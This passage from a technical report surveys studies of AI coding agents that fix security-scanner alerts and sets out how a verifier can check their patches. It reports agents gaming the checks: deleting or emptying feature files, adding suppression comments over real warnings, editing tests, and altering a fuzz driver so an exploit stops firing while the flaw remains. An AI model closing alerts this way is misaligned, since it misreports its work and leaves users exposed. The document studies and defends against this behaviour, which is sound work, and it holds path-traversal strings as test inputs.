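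A patch counted as plausible if the project still built, the warning disappeared, the patch caused no new warnings, and the project's tests passed. This is stricter than checking the alert alone. One of the researchers then inspected the 291 patches and discussed unclear cases with the others. A fix had to follow the rule's documentation and could change the program's behaviour only to correct a bug. A suppression had to silence a false warning.

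| Agent's verdict on the warning | Inspected | Verdict correct | Verdict correct and patch plausible | Patch correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, so fix it | 191 | 186 | 178 | 170 |
| False, so suppress it | 100 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | 291 | 267 | 259 | 251 |

Comparing the last two columns shows that 8 of the 259 plausible patches, or 3%, were wrong. This rejected share excludes every patch that followed a wrong verdict, even if it passed all the automatic checks, although a user would see those patches too.

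Across the full 1,000 warnings, the checks accepted 303 of the agent's 304 suppressions. At most one of the 100 inspected suppressions therefore failed the checks, so at least 18 of the 19 wrong ones passed. Adding the 8 bad fixes gives at least 26 incorrect patches among 277 accepted ones. If all 24 patches with a wrong verdict passed, the total is 32 among 283. So between 9% and 11% of the inspected patches that passed the checks were judged incorrect, and most of these silenced a real warning.

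The three checks could hardly have caught these, because a `//NOSONAR` comment removes the warning without affecting the build or the tests. The agent could also edit a failing test if it judged the test to be wrong. One such edit was justified because the test simulated Windows but expected another system's line endings. A reviewer still has to read these edits, because the tests are one of the checks on the agent's own patch.

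The study provides little evidence about security. Only 31 of the 1,000 warnings concerned it: 12 vulnerabilities and 19 "security hotspots", SonarQube's term for code that someone should review for security. Most of the others were "code smells", which are problems of style or maintainability. The researchers do not give a separate correctness rate for the security warnings. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so its error rate is out of date.

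### Deleting the feature

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested current models and counted deleted features separately. She prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature, and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a call to a function by its old name. Most broke a project's own rules, such as one that bars data-layer code from importing web-layer code.

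The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, tested with three Claude models. With each model, it worked on every pull request five times in each of three settings, giving 125 runs on defective code per model and setting. In the first setting, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems without help. In the second, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, and could try again if findings remained. The third added a check that reported a finding when the agent deleted a file belonging to the new feature.

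A separate program tested whether the planted defect was gone. To pass the stricter judgement, the code also had to compile, and the new feature's files and code had to remain in place.

| Model | Setting | Defect gone | Also builds and keeps the feature | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | No findings | 38% | 26% | 33% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings | 86% | 54% | 38% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 69% | 25% |
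| Sonnet 5.5 | No findings | 72% | 46% | 37% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings | 97% | 70% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| Fable 5.1 | No findings | 80% | 45% | 44% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 93% | 7% |

The second setting most resembles an agent that re-scans its own fix. Judged only by whether the defect was gone, Fable succeeded every time and Sonnet almost every time. But in 29 of its 125 runs, Sonnet deleted or emptied a file belonging to the new feature, or undid a rename that was itself the feature. Fable did so in 17 runs. The deletion check reduced these counts to 2 for Sonnet and 0 for Fable.

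Agents still removed features in ways the deletion check did not cover. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was an import that a validator (code that checks incoming data) needed. In some runs the agent deleted the validator but kept the file, which satisfied both the layering rule and the deletion check. In a security setting, deleting a validator could itself create a vulnerability. Other patches, in C++ and Rust, failed the stricter judgement because they did not compile. Wynter had given the agents no build tools, so they could not have noticed the compile errors.

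On the five pull requests without defects, the unaided agents also made unnecessary code edits in 64% of runs with Haiku, 80% with Fable and 100% with Sonnet. In its remaining runs, Fable deleted the feature. When the checker reported nothing, the agents made no changes in any of 75 runs. However, the unaided agents were instructed to look for problems, while the others only had to fix the findings they received. An agent that receives a false positive is in a worse position than either, because it has been told that a problem exists.

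Wynter also compared the checker's verdict with her scoring program's on 748 runs, and they agreed in 94.8%. In 24 runs the checker reported the defect gone when the scoring program still found it, and gaps in two of the checker's rules explained 14 of these. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, but a different gap caused the checker to report only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs when given the finding, but fixed all four calls in every run without any findings. The larger models avoided the problem by giving the new argument a default value. CodeAssure's developers have since changed the checker to report all four calls.

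Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the same team wrote the checker and the scoring program. Nobody audited the final patches blind to the setting that produced them, and nobody ran the projects' tests. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the claim that CodeAssure helps than on the existence of the deletions, which are easy to count. The sample of 25 defective pull requests is also small. Adding the deletion check produced a statistically significant improvement for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable.

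### Configuration and dependency alerts

The Terraform study by Alsaid and colleagues shows the largest disagreement, but it is based on very few patches. Each of the three models produced 96 repairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model they examined most closely, removed the targeted Checkov finding in 83.3% of its repairs. Only 10.4% of the repaired files were free of all Checkov findings, and Terraform could produce a valid plan, a preview of the changes it would make to the cloud, for 39.6%.

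Neither of the lower figures measures how many repairs were wrong. A good minimal patch would leave any unrelated findings in place. Many real-world files also failed to produce a plan even before any repair, because the test environment lacked components they needed.

The more useful comparison covers 14 repairs of real-world files that produced a plan. Human judges compared each repair with the security aim of the rule and classified ten (71.4%) as deceptive fixes. The rates for the three models ranged from 57.1% to 71.4%. Nine of the ten involved the wildcard rule, so the 71.4% shouldn't be applied to Terraform alerts in general, let alone to the 83.3%. Newer models have also replaced all three.

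Alsaid and colleagues cite an earlier study by Low and colleagues with a less extreme result. In it, a GPT-4 system cleared 84.7% of Checkov alarms, but 20.4% of the fixes that appeared successful either produced an invalid configuration or did not address the actual problem.

An agent fixing a vulnerable dependency may fail to upgrade it, or may upgrade it and break the software. *VulnBump* (2026) checked for both failures by re-scanning each patched project, building it and running its tests. The benchmark compared Claude Code alone, Claude Code with a scan from Snyk, a commercial scanner, and the specialised Evo Remediation Agent.

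| Agent | Failed attempts | Re-scan was the first check to fail | Another check failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 124 | 107 | 17 |
| Claude Code with Snyk scan | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| Evo Remediation Agent | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The scan helped Claude Code considerably, but mainly with failures that a re-scan can detect. All three agents had about 20 other failures, which made up 14% of failures for Claude Code alone and 70% for Evo. All 21 of Evo's other failures broke the build or the tests. As an agent gets better at closing alerts, it therefore leaves fewer bad patches, but re-scanning catches a smaller proportion of them. A re-scan, a build and the tests together would also have accepted 19 Claude Code attempts that failed only a strict check on the project's dependencies.

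### Why the gaps differ

The studies measured different things, and an average of their results would describe no real population of patches.

| Study | Automatic check | Stricter judgement | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | CodeQL alert gone | Researchers looked for lost or broken functionality | 10–21% |
| *CodeCureAgent* | Build, SonarQube re-scan and tests | One researcher used the rule's documentation | 9–11% |
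| Wynter, findings only | Planted defect gone | Code builds and keeps the feature | 15–38% |
| Wynter, findings and deletion check | Planted defect gone | Code builds and keeps the feature | 6–25% |
| Alsaid and colleagues | Checkov finding gone and plan valid | Human judges used the rule's security aim | 57–71% of a few judged repairs |

Part of the variation comes from the type of rule. In Wynter's study, the unaided models repaired nearly all the defects that were visible in the code. On rules about a project's architecture, Fable got rid of the defect in 37 of 45 runs, but only 13 of those were proper repairs. In the other 24, it removed the feature. An agent can see that deleting the offending code will satisfy a rule without knowing what the rule is for. The gap is probably smaller for security rules with an obvious correct repair, but none of the studies tests this directly, since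 Xiao and colleagues do not break down the rejected patches by rule.

Most of CodeCureAgent's errors came from misjudging whether an alert was real, and the type of weakness also affects how well an agent makes that judgement. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compared three agent frameworks at filtering out false positives and found that the benefit depended strongly on the underlying model and the type of weakness. An organisation that lets an agent dismiss alerts should therefore measure the agent's errors separately for each type.

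A stricter judge will also find a larger gap in the same set of patches. With findings and the deletion check, Fable repaired 100% of Wynter's pull requests when the feature's files only had to survive, but 93% when the code also had to compile. Running the software's tests might have lowered the figure again. Studies that begin with a crash or an exploit instead of an alert suggest that the drop can be larger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which the newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. For complex vulnerabilities, Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a full-fix rate of 26.0% and a later review in which 86% of patches blocked the supplied exploit.

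None of the judges in the table assessed whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and none reported trying other routes to the same flaw. A careful security reviewer would therefore probably reject a larger share of patches than the table shows, except in the Terraform study, where one rule dominates.

The effect of letting the agent see the check's result is less clear. Wynter's findings lowered the rejected share for Sonnet and Fable but raised it slightly for Haiku, and the agents with findings also had different instructions and a second attempt. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would give two groups of agents the same alerts and instructions, let only one group re-run the scanner, and have reviewers judge the patches without knowing which group wrote them.

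More capable models do not necessarily have a smaller gap between alert checks and stricter judgements. Fable, the largest of Wynter's three models, had the highest rejected share (44%) when it worked without findings, because it deleted features most often. When it received findings and the deletion check, its rejected share was among the lowest. We therefore cannot simply adjust the older results from Xiao and colleagues downwards for newer models.

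These figures also cannot be applied directly to a pull request from GitHub's agentic autofix, because Xiao and colleagues' models, unlike GitHub's agent, could not re-run CodeQL and revise their patches. To estimate the share of patches that would be rejected in its own code, a team can take a random sample of the alerts the agent closed, have someone review each patch without relying on the scanner's result, and count the rejections. If the reviewer rejects 6 of 50, the estimate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 24%.

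## Confirming the alert and re-scanning independently

If an alert is a false positive, an agent can close it but has no vulnerability to remove. The verifier (the person or system that accepts or rejects the patch) should therefore confirm the alert before the agent starts.

### How often alerts are false

The OWASP Benchmark tests scanners on 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a planted vulnerability and 1,325 are safe. *Sifting the Noise* ran four scanners on it with their default rules.

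| Scanner | Flagged programs that were vulnerable | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 60.3% | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| Semgrep | 56.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| SonarQube | 51.9% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Joern | 54.7% | 8.2% | 7.2% |

A scanner that flagged every program would score 51.6% in the first column, so SonarQube's alerts carried almost no information here. One of the safe programs stores a visitor's text in a map under one key and a fixed word under another, then runs a system command containing the fixed word. CodeQL and Semgrep both wrongly reported command injection because neither tracked which key held which value.

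Programs written for a benchmark may be unusually hard or easy, so the same researchers also sampled alerts from real projects. They ran CodeQL on 79 vulnerable versions of Java projects and sampled 50 of its 3,426 alerts. Of these, 31 (62%) were false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 74%. In a second sample of 50, from five C and C++ projects, 22 were false. Some of the rules in that second sample flag dead code or suspicious comments, so even a true alert there may not indicate an exploitable flaw.

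*VULNSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used five tools to scan the 200 most-starred C and C++ projects on GitHub, producing 45,440 alerts about memory errors such as buffer overflows. The researchers' system, which combines a language model with program analysis, found support for 1,040 alerts and filtered out the other 97.7%. Merging alerts with the same cause left 486 possible defects. The researchers could run the affected program for 154 of these, and they reproduced 104. Maintainers had replied about 26 and confirmed 24.

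The 97.7% figure comes from the system's own classifications and includes alerts it could not decide. On 187 alerts with known answers, the system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Those error rates don't carry over to the large scan. The system accepted 6 of the 97 known false alarms, and at that rate it would have accepted over 2,000 false alarms in the large scan, twice as many as all the alerts it accepted there. The study is good evidence that at least 104 of the defects were real and that most of the alerts were probably not worth a patch, but it doesn't establish a false-positive rate.

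*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) examines why alerts are false. The researchers ran CodeQL's security-extended suite on 167 Java project versions, each with a known vulnerability, and selected the ten queries with the most false positives. These queries produced 19,456 alerts that did not match the known vulnerability, and a single query about untrusted text in log files accounted for 60% of them. The researchers reviewed 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand. This study doesn't provide a general false-positive rate either, because they chose the noisiest queries and left out sampled cases that looked real.

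In 37% of the 500 cases, CodeQL had missed a check or some other constraint that made the code safe. In 29%, the code ran somewhere an attacker could not reach, such as a test. In 28%, CodeQL was wrong about who controlled the data or who could see the output. The remaining 6% involved locks that the program did release, or output that no browser would interpret. For the path query, the most common cause, in 24 of 50 cases, was an existing check. An agent that receives one of these alerts may rewrite a check that already works.

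### Checking a single alert

Sajadi and colleagues recorded the same five facts about each alert, and a verifier can do likewise:

- where the code runs, e.g., in production, in a test or in an offline tool;
- who can control the value at the source;
- what kind of value they control, such as a whole path or only an identifier;
- whether that value reaches the sink, or only affects which branch the program takes;
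- what protection lies in between.

The alert in the download example is real because any visitor can control the file name, and the original function passes it to `open` without checking it. By contrast, CodeQL flagged an SQL command in Apache Tika's offline evaluation tool, which reads files supplied by the person running it.

Some verdicts depend on which users the software's owner trusts. In Apache Kylin, a value from a web request helps determine where the server copies a file, but only administrators can make the request, so Sajadi and colleagues called the alert false. If a company let its customers act as project administrators, the same alert could be real. The verifier should write down the reason for each "false positive" verdict so that someone can revisit it when circumstances change.

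The code that shows whether an alert is real is often far from the flagged line. In the web server nginx, the scanner Infer warned that copying the name of an error level might overflow a buffer. The buffer holds 2,048 bytes, and the longest name, in a table elsewhere in the file, is six bytes long. Chen and colleagues used 43 false alarms from the image library libtiff to test how much such context matters. Their full system accepted 4 of them as real. When the model did not receive the related code at the start, it accepted 16. When it received the code but nobody checked the program relationships it cited, such as which object a function receives, it accepted 14. A verifier who uses a model to confirm alerts should therefore ask it to cite specific code and then check the citations.

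A model's verdict alone is not enough to confirm an alert. In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) gave agents 299 groups of real findings mixed with 2,438 presumed false ones. The best agent was right about 16.9% of the groups it called real, compared with 10.9% for an agent guessing at random. The presumed false findings came from Semgrep and nobody reviewed them all, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Models can also dismiss real vulnerabilities, which is more dangerous. In the Java sample from *Sifting the Noise*, GPT-5 running in the OpenHands framework recognised the most false alerts (93%), but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

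A working PoC is the strongest confirmation. Without one, the verifier can still accept an alert on the evidence above. If that evidence is unclear, the verifier should record the alert as undecided and count any patch for it separately from confirmed fixes.

### Vulnerability records that describe nothing

Dependency alerts need a different check, because the vulnerability record itself may be wrong. In July 2026 someone published 55 advisories, many about the database SQLite, and the entries appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabricated, probably by a language model.

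One record, CVE-2026-51303, described a memory error that SQLite 3.51.3 had supposedly fixed. Berger compared that version with 3.51.2 and found no change to the file in question. The accompanying proof of concept was not valid SQL. Another record cited line 3,555 of a file that has 2,706 lines. The US National Vulnerability Database had nevertheless rated several of the records critical.

Suppose a scanner relied on the first record and flagged a project that used version 3.51.2. An agent would upgrade to 3.51.3, which would close the alert without removing any vulnerability. Berger warns that agents may also try to patch functions that don't exist.

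Berger's procedure is a good model for the verifier. He checked out the exact version named in the record, looked for the functions and lines it cited, built the software in an isolated container, and ran the PoC with a tool that detects memory errors. A quicker first step is to look for the vulnerability on the maintainers' security page and for a link to the commit that fixed it. Neither check is conclusive, since a new vulnerability may not be listed there yet.

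SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that the fake records were gone by 4 August and that nobody at MITRE, the non-profit that published them, had contacted his team. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch at once, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. Berger had found a real bug behind one of the 55 advisories. If MITRE also withdrew that advisory's record, any alert based on it would close even though nobody had changed the code.

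### Writing the security requirement

Once the alert is confirmed, the verifier writes down what the patch must achieve. For the download site, the requirement could be:

> The server opens a file selected by a visitor's input only if the file's real location, after following any symbolic links, is inside `/srv/files`.

This sentence is testable because it specifies who the attacker is, what they control and exactly where the boundary lies. Anyone can take a file name, work out the file's real location and decide whether the server should have opened it. The sentence also covers the preview function, whose file names come from the same visitors through a queue.

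Other wordings of the requirement are weaker. "Close the `py/path-injection` alert" judges the fix by the scanner's result. "Fix the path traversal in `download()`" leaves out the preview function. "Check the path with `startswith`" prescribes a method, and the flawed prefix check would satisfy it. If nobody can write the requirement because they don't know who controls the data or what the boundary is, the alert isn't confirmed yet. The fictitious SQLite bug would have failed this test, because the requirement would have had to describe behaviour that nobody could find in the code.

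The agent should receive the whole sentence, unlike the models in the Terraform study by Alsaid and colleagues, which never saw the security aim.

### Withholding some of the checks

AppSec Santa's objection to agents that repeat a scan until the alert closes applies to any check an agent can re-run. The verifier should therefore keep back some cases that follow from the requirement:

| Case | Required result | Who sees it beforehand |
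|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | Served | Agent and verifier |
| `../../etc/passwd` | Refused | Agent and verifier |
| `../files-old/x` | Refused | Verifier only |
| A link in `/srv/files` that points to `/etc/passwd` | Refused | Verifier only |
| `../../etc/passwd` in a preview message | Refused | Verifier only |
| `2026/report.pdf` | Served | Verifier only |

Withholding cases makes it harder for an agent to reach a real fix, because it gets less feedback. Giving the agent the full requirement reduces this problem, since the hidden cases add no new requirements. The agent can also keep re-running the scanner that raised the alert, but the verifier withholds the results of the broader query suite, the second analyser and the custom query described later in this section.

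The hidden cases should be stored outside the repository, because an agent that can search the project will find any stored inside it. A case also becomes less useful once the agent has seen it. If `../files-old/x` gets past the patch and the verifier reports that exact path, the agent may block only that folder. It is better to tell the agent which part of the requirement failed and test the next patch with a different name, such as `../files2/x`.

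### Scanning the old and new code with the same settings

The verifier scans both the original and the patched code with identical settings, using the original as a control. If the scan of the original code doesn't show the alert, its absence from the patched code is not evidence that the patch cleared it. This check catches re-scans that leave out the rule behind the alert, such as running CodeQL's default suite when the alert came from a custom query.

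Identical settings means the same scanner version, rules, build command and list of folders, and for dependency alerts the same copy of the vulnerability database. Sajadi and colleagues, for example, specify CodeQL 2.25.4 with version 1.11.2 of its Java queries. These details matter because a static scanner's results can change with its parser, the build and the choice of rules, as *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) points out.

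The agent must not be able to change any of these settings. One way to prevent this is to keep them in a separate repository and run the scan as a job that ignores configuration files on the patched branch. The agent should not edit the rules either, even to remove false positives. Sajadi and colleagues carefully changed CodeQL's queries to remove 82% of the false positives they had reviewed, but they also lost 7 of 56 true results.

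The scan should cover as much code as possible, so that it also checks a vulnerable function the agent has moved to a folder the scanner would normally skip. According to Semgrep's documentation, this means putting an empty `.semgrepignore` file in the main folder and, for scans run through Semgrep's platform, clearing the list of ignored paths there. The verifier should also start without saved results. Evron found one tool that kept reusing old "clean" verdicts after its own logic had changed, and another that could skip any repository that already had a results file.

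These precautions catch closures caused by changed settings, excluded folders and stale results, but not a patch that exploits a gap in the scanner itself. If a CodeQL query raises no alert on code with the incomplete prefix check, running the same query under other settings will not raise one either.

### Ignoring suppressions

Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` option, listed in its command-line reference, stops an agent's `# nosemgrep` comment from hiding the alert. Alerts suppressed earlier in the project will also reappear, but they show up in both scans, so only the new suppressions need attention.

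Some platforms make this harder. In the GitLab request *Add support to SAST for the --disable-nosem option*, a user complained that GitLab's built-in scan offered no way to pass the option to Semgrep. A verifier can run Semgrep directly instead. On Semgrep's own platform, a line marked with an ignore comment still generates a finding, but the platform sets it to "Ignored", so anyone who counts only open findings would miss it. Semgrep's guide to ignoring code also describes a setting that controls whether such comments work.

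For scanners without such an option, the verifier can search the patch for new markers such as `NOSONAR` and `@SuppressWarnings`. Old suppressions are also worth checking occasionally, because they could hide a future warning even if they silence none now. *Sifting the Noise* cites a study in which 50.8% of suppressions no longer silenced any warning because the code had changed.

This step catches suppressed alerts and nothing else. A patch without suppressions can still contain an inadequate check.

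### Comparing every alert

The verifier should sort all alerts from the two scans into those that disappeared, those that remain and those that are new, because checking only for the original alert ignores most of the results.

Suppose the scan of the original code covers 412 files and reports 31 alerts, while the scan of the patched code covers 411 files and reports 24. The patch was supposed to fix one alert, but the second scan has seven fewer alerts and one fewer file. The agent may have deleted a feature, moved code out of the scan, or changed the code so that the scanner can no longer trace the data flow behind several alerts. Someone who checks only that the target alert closed would miss all of this. New alerts matter too, because an agent can move a flaw from one function to another.

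Semgrep's `--baseline-commit` option compares two versions but reports only findings that are absent from the earlier one. To see which alerts disappeared, the verifier needs a full scan of each version.

Matching alerts by rule, function, source and sink works better than matching them by line number, because an edit near the top of a file shifts every line below it and would make old alerts look new. Rule names can also change between scanner versions, and GitLab does not guarantee stable rule IDs, according to its *Document nosemgrep comment behavior in SAST*. This is another reason to use one version for both scans. The verifier should compare the scanner's raw output, not the statuses in a dashboard. Evron describes a tool that merges a returning bug into its old record and keeps the old "fixed" status, so the bug never reappears in the report.

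If the agent's edit breaks the data flow for the target alert alone, the two scans look the same as they would after a correct fix, so comparing them can miss that the vulnerability remains.

### Using a broader set of queries

CodeQL's security-extended suite adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity to the default set, according to GitHub's documentation. The larger suite can catch a patch that replaces one weakness with another that the default queries don't cover. It also produces more false positives, but the verifier needs to examine only the alerts that didn't appear in a scan of the original code.

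A clean result from the broader suite is still limited evidence. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, the ten selected queries covered 81 of the known vulnerabilities and detected 7 of them. The path query detected 5 of 52. These figures exaggerate the problem for a verifier, because CodeQL has already detected the flaw under repair and so must recognise its source and sink. But they show how much vulnerable code can go undetected when an agent moves the data along a route CodeQL doesn't follow. A larger suite also can't help if none of its queries cover the mistake, which may be the case for the incomplete prefix check in Python.

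### Adding a second analyser

A second scanner may detect a route or a faulty check that the first one misses. It is useful only if it also flagged the original code. If Semgrep never reported the download function, the absence of an alert on the patched version is not evidence that the fix worked.

Scanners from different makers can also share many of the same errors. Of the 1,325 safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark, CodeQL wrongly flagged 904. SonarQube and Semgrep both flagged at least 746 of those. Together with Semgrep's overall rate, these counts imply that Semgrep flagged at least 83% of the safe programs that CodeQL got wrong, but at most 58% of those it got right. If their errors were unrelated, both figures would be about 75%. As the map example suggests, one reason may be that scanners simplify programs in similar ways to keep the analysis fast.

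After a fix, shared misses matter more than these shared false alarms, and the evidence on them comes from studies of real vulnerabilities. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) cites a test on 192 vulnerabilities in 27 C projects, in which individual analysers missed 47% to 80%. Combinations of analysers missed 30% to 69% but flagged 15 percentage points more functions. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* cites a study in which seven Java scanners together missed 70.9% of vulnerabilities. If seven scanners each detected only 11% of vulnerabilities and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss about 44%. The 11% is the lowest individual detection rate in a separate study cited by the same paper, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests substantial overlap in what scanners miss.

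Agreement between two scanners should therefore raise the verifier's confidence by less than it would if their errors were independent. Pairing CodeQL with the research tool IRIS, for example, adds little because IRIS builds on CodeQL. A scanner based on a language model is less likely to miss what a rule-based engine misses, but it tends to raise more false alarms.

If the second scanner reports a flaw in the patched code, the verifier should confirm the new alert the same way it confirmed the first. If the alert is false and the verifier sends it straight back to the agent, the agent could replace a correct check to clear the alert.

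### Searching for the same mistake elsewhere

The steps so far compare alerts that existing rules can raise. None of them finds the unrepaired preview function if no rule treats the message queue as a source. For that, the verifier can write a rule from the requirement. Suppose the project's policy after the fix is that code must pass every visitor-supplied file name through `safe_path`. A simple Semgrep rule looks for calls that don't:

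```yaml
rules:
  - id: open-without-safe-path
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This call to open() does not use safe_path()
    patterns:
      - pattern: open(...)
      - pattern-not: open(safe_path(...), ...)
```

The rule ignores where the data comes from, so it flags the preview function whether or not the scanner tracks data from the queue. It also flags harmless calls, such as one that opens a fixed configuration file, so someone has to review the results. This takes a few minutes in a project with 20 calls to `open`, but the rule would need narrowing in a project with 5,000. The verifier should first check that the rule flags the original download function and not the repaired one.

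Such a rule catches patches that repair only the flagged location. It misses code that reads files in other ways, such as `Path.read_bytes()`, unless the verifier adds a pattern for each. It also passes every call that uses `safe_path`, even if that function contains the incomplete prefix check.

An agent can help write these rules, preferably one other than the agent that wrote the patch. Sajadi and colleagues asked Codex and Claude Code to adapt CodeQL queries so that they no longer raised a given false positive. Without an example to follow, about a third of the agents' queries compiled and 28% succeeded. For the path query, none of the ten attempts compiled. With a relevant example as a template, over 90% of all queries compiled, and the success rates rose to 56% for Codex and 62% for Claude Code. These rates may not transfer, because removing a false positive is a different task from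 finding similar flaws, but they suggest starting from an existing query. Since many queries compiled but still failed, a query that compiles and reports nothing needs a test on the original vulnerable code before anyone relies on it.

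## Replaying the exploit and looking for other ways in

Running an attack tests the program itself, so the result doesn't depend on which sources and checks a scanner's rules recognise. The verifier first runs the proof-of-concept exploit against the original code, where it should succeed, and then against the patched code, where it should fail. This tests only one attack, so the verifier then tries others that would break the same security requirement.

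### Replaying the recorded attack

On the download site, the recorded attack is a request for `../../etc/passwd`. The verifier runs the site in an isolated container and puts a random string, the marker, into every file outside `/srv/files` that an attack will try to read. If a response contains the marker, the attack worked. A short script can send the request and classify the result:

```python
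def replay(site, name, marker):
    try:
        normal = requests.get(site, params={"name": "report.pdf"}, timeout=5)
        attack = requests.get(site, params={"name": name}, timeout=5)
    except requests.RequestException:
        return "inconclusive"
    if marker in attack.text:
        return "reproduced"
    if normal.status_code == 200 and attack.status_code == 403:
        return "blocked"
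    return "inconclusive"
```

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) uses the same three results in a system that repairs a vulnerability and then attacks its own patch. "Inconclusive" covers timeouts, failed builds and broken test programs. An inconclusive run earns a patch no credit, because otherwise an agent could pass by breaking the test.

The verifier then works through four steps:

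1. Run the script on the original code. It must return "reproduced". If it doesn't, the PoC or the container is at fault, and a later failure would mean nothing.
2. Apply the patch to a fresh copy, rebuild it, and check that the new build is the one running.
3. Run the same script with the same files and settings. It must return "blocked".
4. Find the line of code that refused the request.

The fourth step is there because an attack can fail for the wrong reason. An agent that has seen the PoC could write a patch that refuses any name containing `passwd`, and the script would return "blocked". The ordinary request for `report.pdf` catches some other cases, such as when the agent has deleted the download feature or the test user's login has expired. That request then fails too, and the script returns "inconclusive".

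The verifier should also run the PoC from its own copy of the test files. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory error in a video decoder that an earlier repair agent appeared to fix. The agent had changed how buffers were allocated in the fuzz driver, the small program that feeds test inputs to the decoder. The PoC stopped triggering the error, but the decoder was unchanged and still vulnerable. Iranmanesh and colleagues guard against this by restoring the attack files whenever the patching agent changes them.

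A patch can also block an attack by ending the program. Zheng and colleagues' tool does this deliberately, inserting a check that ends the program just before it would access memory outside a buffer. They offer the check as a temporary measure until developers write a permanent repair. An attacker can no longer corrupt memory but can still shut the program down, so a verifier should reject such a patch as a final fix if the service must keep running.

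### Trying variants

The incomplete `startswith` patch passes the replay. The table shows the results of the verifier's other attacks on the original site, the incomplete patch, and the corrected version, which adds the separator and follows links. These results come from reading the code.

| Attack | Original | Incomplete check | Corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../../etc/passwd` | Reproduced | Blocked | Blocked |
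| `/etc/passwd` | Reproduced | Blocked | Blocked |
| `../files-old/x` | Reproduced | Reproduced | Blocked |
| A link in `/srv/files` that points to `/etc/passwd` | Reproduced | Reproduced | Blocked |
| `../../etc/passwd` in a preview message | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |

The last attack works on all three versions because both patches changed only the `download` function. The corrected check is sound, but the patch containing it still fails the requirement.

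Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same prefix mistake in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives and is used throughout the Maven build system. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could write a file outside the target folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the entry's full path starts with the target folder's path. This blocked the reported entry, but the folder's path lacked a trailing separator, so for a folder called `target` the check still accepted `../target_EVIL/f`. The project added the separator in 2025. Until then, anyone who replayed only the reported archive would have approved the 2016 fix.

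The verifier can find variants by changing the input, e.g., to an absolute path or a link, or by changing the entry point, e.g., to the preview function. The search for calls to `open` that bypass `safe_path` gives a list of candidates, and each one that a visitor can reach needs its own PoC. The PoC for the preview function puts a message on the queue and checks whether the function reads the marker.

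A verifier can also read the patch and attack the new check. Suppose an agent had removed every `../` from the file name instead of checking the final path. A visitor could then request `....//....//etc/passwd`. Removing `../` from `....//` leaves `../`, so the patch itself creates the path it was meant to block. This request fails on the original code because the server has no folder named `....`, so a verifier who tried only attacks that worked before the patch would miss it. However, if an attack fails on both versions, its failure is not evidence that the patch works.

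A new attack counts against the patch only if it violates the written requirement. If a customer can download another customer's report from inside `/srv/files`, the site has a serious vulnerability, but not the one the patch was meant to fix. The new vulnerability needs a separate record, and the patch may still be correct.

The verifier can also test whether the set of attacks is good enough. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 353 repair tasks with planted vulnerabilities and hidden exploit tests. They accepted a task only if its hidden tests detected every version in a set of deliberately weakened copies of the correct fix. On the download site, the verifier could delete `+ os.sep` from the corrected check and run all the attacks again. If every attack still fails, the set is missing a sibling-folder case and needs one.

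### Fuzzing from the PoC

Starting a fuzzer from the PoC keeps the search close to the known flaw, because the fuzzer generates inputs by altering the recorded attack. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) ran the fuzzer AFL++ for up to 12 hours per bug in a mode that alters a crashing input and keeps the results that still crash the program. These inputs tend to trigger the same bug by different routes. Wang and colleagues used them to help the agent locate the flaw, and also replayed fuzzer-generated variants against finished patches.

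Some of these inputs trigger a different bug, so a crash in the patched program doesn't necessarily mean that the patch failed. The system in *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests each new patch on the crashes still waiting to be fixed and treats the ones that the patch stops as having the same cause. This works if the patch is correct. But Kim and colleagues saw agents remove the affected function, which would stop all the crashes whatever their cause.

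The verifier can also fuzz the patched program, which may reveal crashes the original code didn't have. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a benchmark for security patches in C and C++, adds fuzzing to its checks, along with differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave.

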